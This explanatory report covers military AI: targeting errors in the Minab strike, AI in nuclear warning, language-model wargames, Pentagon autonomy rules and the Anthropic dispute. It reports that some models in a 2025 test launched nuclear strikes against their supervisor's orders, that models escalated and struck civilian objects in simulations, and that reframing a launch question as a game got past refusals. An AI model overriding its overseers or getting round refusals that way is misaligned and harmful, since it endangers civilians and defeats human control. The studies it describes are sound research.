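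In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken all feasible steps to check whether the school was a military target, and called this worse than negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another American strike the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes.

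Without the Pentagon's report, the account of what went wrong inside Centcom comes largely from unnamed officials. Many news organisations have repeated it, but most of the detail comes from a few investigations, chiefly by Bloomberg and CNN, so the number of articles adds little to its credibility. Some of the officials may have wanted to blame Hegseth's staff cuts, or the software, rather than their own colleagues. The history of the site is much better established, because anyone can compare the satellite images.

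No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude malfunctioned, or that a machine decided to strike the school. Early in the inquiry, officials thought it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error. Investigators later listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Both can be true, since people can rely too much on software that works as designed.

The mistake could also have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. Maven may still have contributed to the more recent mistake by letting planners assemble a long list of targets quickly, and by presenting an old record in the same form as a new one. Just Security raises the possibility, for investigators to examine, that such a tool gave the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

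### Whether better software would have caught the error

Some targeting experts, by contrast, think Minab shows the need for more automation. A program could compare every proposed target with a public service such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. The school had been operating openly for about a decade, so this check might well have found it. The analysts had thousands of records to check and ran out of time, but a computer could make the comparison quickly. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, the function has already caught some anomalies.

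Commanders had bypassed the software's warning that a record was old. A warning that a map shows a school at the target's coordinates is much more informative, and a commander in a hurry would find it much harder to justify skipping the check. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that 600 of the records are old, including those ten. If the program flags every old record, only one flag in 60 points to a real mistake, and checking them all at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours. If a map comparison flags 30 targets and eight of them are wrong, more than one flag in four is right, and the checks take ten hours.

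The comparison in this example still misses two of the ten. Public maps have gaps, especially in poor or closed countries. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, so a person should review any conflict the comparison finds, rather than the software removing the target automatically. Staff who know that Maven now looks for old data may also check less themselves. They relied on it to do this even before it had the function, and they will have more reason to if the function works well.

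A simpler fix, requiring no AI, would have been to link two databases. An American analyst had recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, and the link could have put that note next to the target entry. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying profession and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

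Better software would therefore probably have helped in Minab, if commanders had allowed time to act on what it found. It would have helped less in Gaza, because a database link or a map cannot show who is carrying a phone, and the reported limit on bystander deaths would have applied however accurate the target list was.

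## AI in nuclear warning and crisis advice, 2018 to 2026

American officers used Maven to prepare conventional strikes on Iran. Software is also doing more of the work in nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or hold back the use of its own nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the American network has about 250 separate systems by some estimates, and that the Pentagon is replacing many of them.

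No state is known to have given the launch decision to AI. But according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told the New York Times that AI systems now shape all the information and analysis behind that decision. This is probably an overstatement, since the publicly known uses are more limited.

### Programmes on record and proposals

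American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Some of the sensors use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. GDIT has a contract to bring machine learning into US Strategic Command's data systems and strengthen its cyber defences, GovConWire reports.

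Planning software for conventional war is further along. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American initiatives from 2024 and 2025 that use language models or probably will. The clearest case is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. It is meant to take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and simulate courses of action, at first for the American commands in Europe and the Pacific. These commands would fight any war with Russia or China, so a plan drafted for a conventional war could affect whether that war became nuclear.

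Most other uses of AI in this area are only proposals. Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. The Federation of American Scientists expects that AI may move into decision support as confidence in it grows. Strategic Command says it wants AI to improve decision-making, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. There is no public evidence that any program recommends nuclear options to a president.

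### The case for AI in missile warning

Some specialists see opportunities as well as risks in using AI in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp made this argument in 2024 and return to it in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). One opportunity is to reduce false alarms. If a program had discarded 95 percent of the alarms that American duty officers evaluated in 1979 and 1980, the officers would have had one about every 74 days instead of two a week, and much more time to evaluate each.

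Any alarm that remained would still almost certainly be false. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack after a single alarm was about 1 in 27,000. Removing 95 percent of the false alarms would raise it to about 1 in 1,350. An officer who knew that the program had discarded the obvious mistakes might take the next alarm much more seriously than those odds justify.

Developers have plenty of data for this task, because satellites and radars constantly record sunlight on clouds, falling debris, space launches and missile tests. They also have plenty of data for detecting faulty sensors. A program can learn how a radar and a satellite normally behave and report when their readings stop matching. In June 1980, a program with its own connection to the radars might have reported that they had detected none of the missiles shown on Strategic Air Command's screen.

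### What the software would not know

Recognising a real attack is much harder to learn because, as Wiener and Horowitz pointed out, developers would have only simulations to train the program on. A missile test shows only how one missile looks when it rises from a known site and nobody is interfering with the sensors. In an attack, the program might have to track 300 missiles with decoys, through jamming, using the few satellites that still work. A program could therefore be excellent at discarding routine false alarms and still fail in an attack.

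A program that receives only sensor data would also lack political context. Suppose sensors detect four missiles from a submarine two days after a coup. A diplomat may know that the new government announced a test, or that part of the navy has refused to recognise that government. The program would have only the four tracks and an estimate of where the missiles will land. Developers could add news reports and diplomatic cables, but an enemy could plant false ones. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND feared commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed wrong information.

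Faster software does not guarantee a president more time to question a warning. If a program cuts verification from four minutes to one, the president gains three minutes unless planners use them for something else, such as a plan that requires an earlier decision. Centcom's planners used the time Maven saved to strike more targets. In 1980, officers needed the few minutes they had to telephone one another and discover that their screens showed different information.

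James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy and AI, argued in 2020 that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it takes the place of human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. This is a good objection to software that recommends a response, but a weak one to software that reports a broken radar, because that task depends much less on those abilities.

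### How better tracking can frighten a rival

AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it plays no part in the decision to launch. RAND (2018) started from the premise that today's nuclear balance relies on conditions that may not hold, such as countries being able to hide enough of their weapons to retaliate after a first strike.

Suppose a country hides 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. Its rival can find half of them and destroy 90 percent of those it finds, so 55 survive. If better software lets the rival find 90 percent of the launchers, only 19 survive. If missile defences then stop 15 of the 19 missiles, four get through. The rival may have bought the software to track conventional forces and may not intend to strike first, but the other country cannot inspect the software or rely on those intentions.

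The weaker country could build more missiles, disperse them earlier in a crisis or adopt launch on warning. It might also strike first if it expected an attack and believed it would lose most of its force by waiting. Building more missiles is fairly safe but expensive. Launch on warning costs less, but it makes every false alarm more dangerous, including alarms from the country's own AI.

The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, Al Bayan reports. In many of them, the researchers warned that American AI could help find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles before Beijing could respond. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed. To make its force more likely to survive an attack, China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and put missiles on submarines. Some researchers fear that better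 detection could defeat these measures and force China to choose between launching on warning and losing its arsenal.

According to the same account, the time for a nuclear decision could shrink from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because AI does not make missiles fly faster. It might refer to how long China would have to save its missiles after an American decision to attack, but that time would depend on much more than software.

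Fear of American tracking may also exceed the danger. An American president who expected 19 missiles to survive a first strike would have to accept that they might destroy 19 cities, and no one could guarantee that a program would find every launcher. Researchers who want money for new missiles or software have a reason to stress the threat. But Chinese leaders will act on what they believe about American tracking, and outsiders cannot easily correct those beliefs. A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, such as the one China and the United States made in 2024, does nothing to reassure them about tracking.

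China is also researching military AI. A study this year by two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders to catastrophic decisions.

### How two automated defences can start a fight

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait. The northern navy's drone boats fire on any ship that aims a targeting radar at them, because ships usually do this before launching a missile. The southern navy's ships automatically aim a targeting radar at any unidentified boat within 20 kilometres. If a boat fires, the ships sink it and any boats beside it. Once the northern navy has lost three boats, its coastal missiles fire automatically.

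A current carries three northern drone boats to within 19 kilometres of a southern ship. The ship aims its radar at them and one of the boats fires. The ship then sinks all three, and northern coastal missiles hit the ship. This may take two minutes, but a report takes five minutes to reach either admiral. Each navy wrote its rules to defend itself, and every program worked as designed. The northern admiral learns that a ship targeted and sank his boats, and the southern admiral learns that a boat fired on his ship.

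This is inadvertent escalation, and it could spread to nuclear forces. The coastal radar that guided the missiles might also detect nuclear attacks. If the southern navy destroys it, the northern government loses part of its nuclear warning system and may wonder whether that was the purpose. According to Al Bayan, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has warned that AI in conventional forces also shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and encourages automation bias.

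A delay before the coastal missiles fire would give the admirals time to talk, but it might also give a real attacker time to destroy the missiles. The same trade-off made automatic modes attractive on Aegis ships. A delay is easier to accept for weapons that can survive the first attack.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players commanded a mixture of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces in a conventional conflict. The players could set how autonomous their systems were, and they used the settings to show resolve. Handing weapons over to a machine makes a commander's threat both more credible and more dangerous, because the commander can no longer easily back down.

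The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an enemy who kills a ship's crew can expect a stronger response. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. In the strait, a southern captain might turn his ship away to avoid a fight, but the drone boats had no rule for a ship that turned away.

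Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen. The game's designers had to decide how machines that did not yet exist would behave. Without a comparison game in which people controlled every weapon, it is also hard to tell how much of the escalation the machines caused. The game is best read as showing that experienced planners can overlook the mechanism. It provides little evidence about nuclear weapons because the conflict was conventional.

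### Language models in command, 2024

Since then, researchers have used language models as the players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, as the governments of simulated nations. In the simulation, the models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons.

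All five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. A 2025 test of 12 later models gave similar results. Models built to reason at greater length were no safer, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

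Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on the 2024 study, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. She added researchers did not really know why.

### The rules of Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer set of games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

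On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. The number was 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 for threatening to destroy major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

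The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a territorial lead of five points won the game. The rules rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons, because a threat against cities counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 afterwards. Suppose Alpha threatens Beta's cities while Beta makes a lesser nuclear threat worth 350. The two moves are equal if nobody has used a nuclear weapon, but Alpha's is 500 higher if Alpha has already fired one tactical weapon.

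Payne also included accidents. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. If each such action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 20 actions is 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). Accidents occurred in 86 percent of Payne's games.

### What the models did

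The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

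Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme but still serious choice, once a final nuclear warning and once a campaign of several tactical strikes.

Summaries of the study have mixed up these levels. King's College London announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios. In the paper, both sides at least signalled in 95 percent of games. The same share reached the tactical level, and 76 percent reached threats against cities. Games counted as "tactical use" can include some without a strike, because a threat against cities scores above 450 even if no one fires. Payne counts three occasions when a model made such a threat before any nuclear weapon had been used, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower than 95 percent.

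Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear use. But that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level moves, including those that were only signals. For moves at the tactical level or above, the underlying paper gives 18 percent in its text and 14 percent (four of 28 cases) in an appendix table.

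In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance about 3 percent of the time. Gemini had twice cited GPT-5.2's past restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

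Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that accompanied them. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that failure to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". In another, they were told that there was good reason for the nuclear taboo but that all options must be considered. A model that followed these instructions may have been responding to the story as much as to the deadline.

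No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring partly explains this, because a concession gave up territory and saving a city earned no points. Wiener had warned in 1960 about training machines on war games with invented scores. But the rules cannot explain all of the models' behaviour, since GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same rules and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

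### What such games can show about real advisers

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A real AI adviser would give its view to a person, who could reject it, and its developers would probably have adapted it for the work. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a state with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. They are better evidence that a model's behaviour in calm conditions can fail to predict its behaviour under pressure, such as the deadline that a crisis is likely to involve.

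They also point to a danger that a human veto would not remove. If an AI adviser never proposes a concession, a president who chooses from its list of five options may never consider one, which would be an error of omission. The president's staff could require at least one concession on every list, but the adviser might still describe that concession as a disaster.

Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. People may behave differently in games than in life. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

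### Later tests

The companies that made the three models Payne used have since released newer ones, as he expected. His code is public, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of his games with the newer models. Two papers from August 2026 come closest, and both examine how much a model's answer depends on the way someone asks the question.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of nine rounds between two fictional countries, then asked for a move in the tenth on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only the language of the instructions varied. Only one country had nuclear weapons, so the scenario tested willingness to strike when there was no threat of retaliation. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese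 than in English.

Several of the nine models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a planning exercise.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions. Its own scenarios involve real states instead of fictional ones. Its tests use repeated runs, put the possible answers in random order and add framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. This is a better way to test an adviser than a single game, because a commander learns very little about a crisis from advice that reverses when a staff officer describes the crisis in slightly different words.

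### Legal and moral risk in conventional targeting

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets in a conventional conflict, a use closer to the contracts on record. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 multi-turn crisis simulations set in three regions. Drinkall measured how often they attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and scored their attacks for expected civilian casualties.

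All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after the early turns would therefore have underestimated how harmful the models' choices became.

Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept. It tested public models without military adaptation, so the results do not predict how a specialised system would behave. But they support Drinkall's conclusion that an armed force choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A buyer could run the same test on the adapted version before signing the contract.

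### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 suggests that an AI adviser outside nuclear command can cause a crisis between nuclear powers. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes this account to the Pentagon. The outlet is a weak source, and the account leaves out what the chatbot wrote and who discovered the mistake.

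Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group in Washington, said public reports suggested that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. He believed nobody had designed the tool for that job. If the account is right, the most important safeguards in such a case are ordinary ones, such as requiring a second analyst to trace every claim to its source before anyone plans a boarding.

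## National rules, command responsibility and company limits, 2012 to 2026

An armed force can set its own rules, such as requiring a second analyst to trace a chatbot's claims. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also a rule of this kind. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

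### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither this version nor the 2012 one defines "appropriate". Neither version requires a person to approve each attack, so a commander who sends a drone to search an empty stretch of sea for warships might exercise enough judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time.

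The directive also requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or prompt an operator for instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Lawyers must review whether the weapon is legal.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Leaving the level of judgment open makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But an undefined standard is hard to enforce, because a commander can call almost any level appropriate.

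Pentagon officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive explains how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which need no operator once activated.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can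 reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially from what the officials approved. This partly addresses Mako's worry about software updates, but someone still has to decide which changes are substantial.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how precisely its operator has chosen the target. An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, but one who sets it to attack any tank of a certain model has not. The table applies the directive's definitions to some typical systems.

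| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles, with an operator who can stop it | No, because it is supervised local defence |
| The same kind of supervised defence for an uncrewed vessel | No |
| Jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
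| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Yes, twice |
| Separate software that proposes targets to an officer | Probably not, because the directive covers only weapon systems |

Several of the systems behind the worst known accidents would therefore have needed no senior review. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, would have been exempt because they were defending troops and their crews could hold fire. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing, training and displays, which address what went wrong more directly than senior review does.

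The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all, so some weapons may never have been proposed. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

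### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump used *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* to order an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The deadline passed, and by late September the Pentagon had not published a new version, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean account of a Washington Post report. No later version is publicly known, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Reviewing the rules every year could keep them up to date with the technology, but it also gives officials a regular chance to loosen them.

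In April 2026 the Pentagon approved changes to its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, without announcing them. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes possible future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. This reply is about current practice, so it does not contradict the chapter's description of possible future systems.

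### The British debate

Britain has required that people always choose the targets, a stricter rule than the United States has had. Its defence officials were considering dropping this requirement in mid-2026, and other NATO countries were having similar debates, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

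Jamming partly supports this argument. If jamming cut the link before the pilot had found a target, a British drone would have to turn back, while a Russian one could keep searching. A strict version of the rule might also forbid a ship's automatic gun from firing at a missile seconds from impact.

The case for keeping the rule is that a person may have information the software lacks, and that nobody has shown the software can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A senior American special operations officer, whose government is pushing for such weapons, warned that troops have to make sure AI uses violence "only where we intend it". Even if an enemy ignored this problem, Britain would still face it and would still be legally bound to spare civilians.

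Britain could allow software to choose targets only in defence against missiles and drones, much as the American exemptions do. This would help where there is least time to decide, and keep the rule for attacks on people. Opponents can fairly reply that a rule without exceptions is easier to defend in wartime than one officials have already begun to relax. There is no public record of a British decision.

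### Who answers for a wrong strike

The law of armed conflict requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that they have made a mistake. These duties appear in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

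"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law requires more precautions of planners with three weeks than of a Patriot crew with one minute. A commander cannot cancel an attack by a drone that has no radio link, so any precautions have to come before launch, such as limits on how far the drone can fly and how long it can search.

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, and must make reparation if they break the law. Civilian deaths do not always mean that a state broke the law, because officers can take every feasible precaution and still be wrong. States sometimes pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed aboard Flight 655.

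Convicting a person is harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians, there might be nobody to blame. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could neither foresee nor control. A machine that learns may do things that neither its programmers nor its commander could have predicted, and it makes no sense to punish the machine.

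The usual reply is that people remain responsible for the decision to use the weapon. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command". A commander who cannot predict a particular mistake may still know roughly how many to expect. A commander who knew that a drone mistook 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and sent it to a busy road anyway, could not call the resulting civilian deaths unforeseeable. The same is true of an officer who lowers the score at which software lists a person as a target, or who orders a reviewer to clear 80 targets in a shift.

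If nobody has measured the weapon's error rate, someone can also be held responsible for deciding to use it anyway. There would still be some mistakes that nobody could have prevented, such as a strike on flour trucks that an army had secretly sold that morning. A human pilot would probably have made the same mistake, so the machine does not cause the gap in responsibility in that case.

The reply is therefore convincing about moral responsibility but less so about punishment. One official may have approved the training images, another the cutoff, a third the schedule and a fourth the strike, and a court may find that none of them did enough to be guilty of a crime. An inquiry may then blame the operator who approved the strike, because the operator's role is the easiest to prove. Armed forces could make this less likely by having a named officer sign, before each operation, for the expected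 error rate, the area and the time allowed for checking.

NSPM-11 does little to settle who is accountable for mistaken strikes. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes commanders at every level as personally accountable, but the obligations it lists concern censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, not mistaken strikes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude model used inside Maven, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons in its terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not remove either limit for the Pentagon. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass surveillance would threaten people's privacy.

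The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, cites examples from the court record in which Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a version for national security work, but kept the two limits.

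In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. She found that the government had no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and that it wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

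In Washington, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law applies whatever a supplier's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

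After the ruling, both decisions remained in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review, and no later decision is publicly known.

### Whether a contract is a sound place for limits

Anthropic's two limits have different kinds of justification. The limit on autonomous weapons is mainly a claim about reliability, which a supplier is well placed to make because it has seen how its product fails. The supplier is stating what its product can safely do, as a crane maker does when it rates a crane for ten tonnes, rather than making defence policy. If better models passed realistic tests, this reason for the limit would weaken.

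The limit on surveillance would matter more as models improved, because a more accurate model would let a government watch more people. Elected lawmakers should decide how far a government may watch its citizens, and a company has no special authority to settle the question. But a company may decline to take part, just as Wiener refused military work.

A contract is also a weak safeguard. It binds only one supplier, so a customer who dislikes the terms can look for another. The supplier may not be allowed to see how a classified program uses its model. The terms can also fail to cover the most dangerous uses. When Claude suggested targets in Iran, people approved the attacks, so the limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented a mistaken strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what an autonomous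 weapon is, so a company and an army could read the same clause differently.

The Pentagon has a fair point that a model could get soldiers killed if it refused to work halfway through an operation. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system without approval, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. This deals with interference after delivery. It does not justify forbidding limits that the supplier announces before the sale, because a commander who knows the limits in advance can plan around them or buy another model.

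It would be better for Congress to put both limits into law, because a law would apply to every supplier and the public would know what it permitted. Until then, a supplier's terms can at least make a dispute public, as happened here.

### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

Governments can also oversee nuclear weapons through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of the weapons and the systems around them. These reviews look for ways the weapons might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every country with nuclear weapons now needs reviews that take account of AI.

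Williams identifies three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that people can test the technology adequately. Reviewers of an electronic lock on a warhead can read its specification, cut its power and confirm that it stays locked. A language model that summarises intelligence for a general has no such safe state. If it leaves out the one report that explains a missile test, nobody may notice, because the summary may look as good as any other.

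The model might not be on the reviewers' list, because AI is spreading through intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which can influence a decision to launch without being part of the launch system. Williams adds that the people who build AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review every few years may also soon be out of date. If a supplier updates its model each month, a team that takes a year to finish its review will have examined a version 12 updates old.

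Parnas doubted in 1985 that anyone could adequately test large military software, and AI makes this difficulty worse. When NORAD's line-check message falsely reported 2,020 missiles in 1980, engineers could trace the error to the equipment that prepared the messages, but nobody can trace a model's bad summary to a single faulty part. Reviewers could instead feed false reports into an exercise and see whether officers noticed. This would test people and machines together without requiring anyone to explain the model.

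### What commanders and officials can take away

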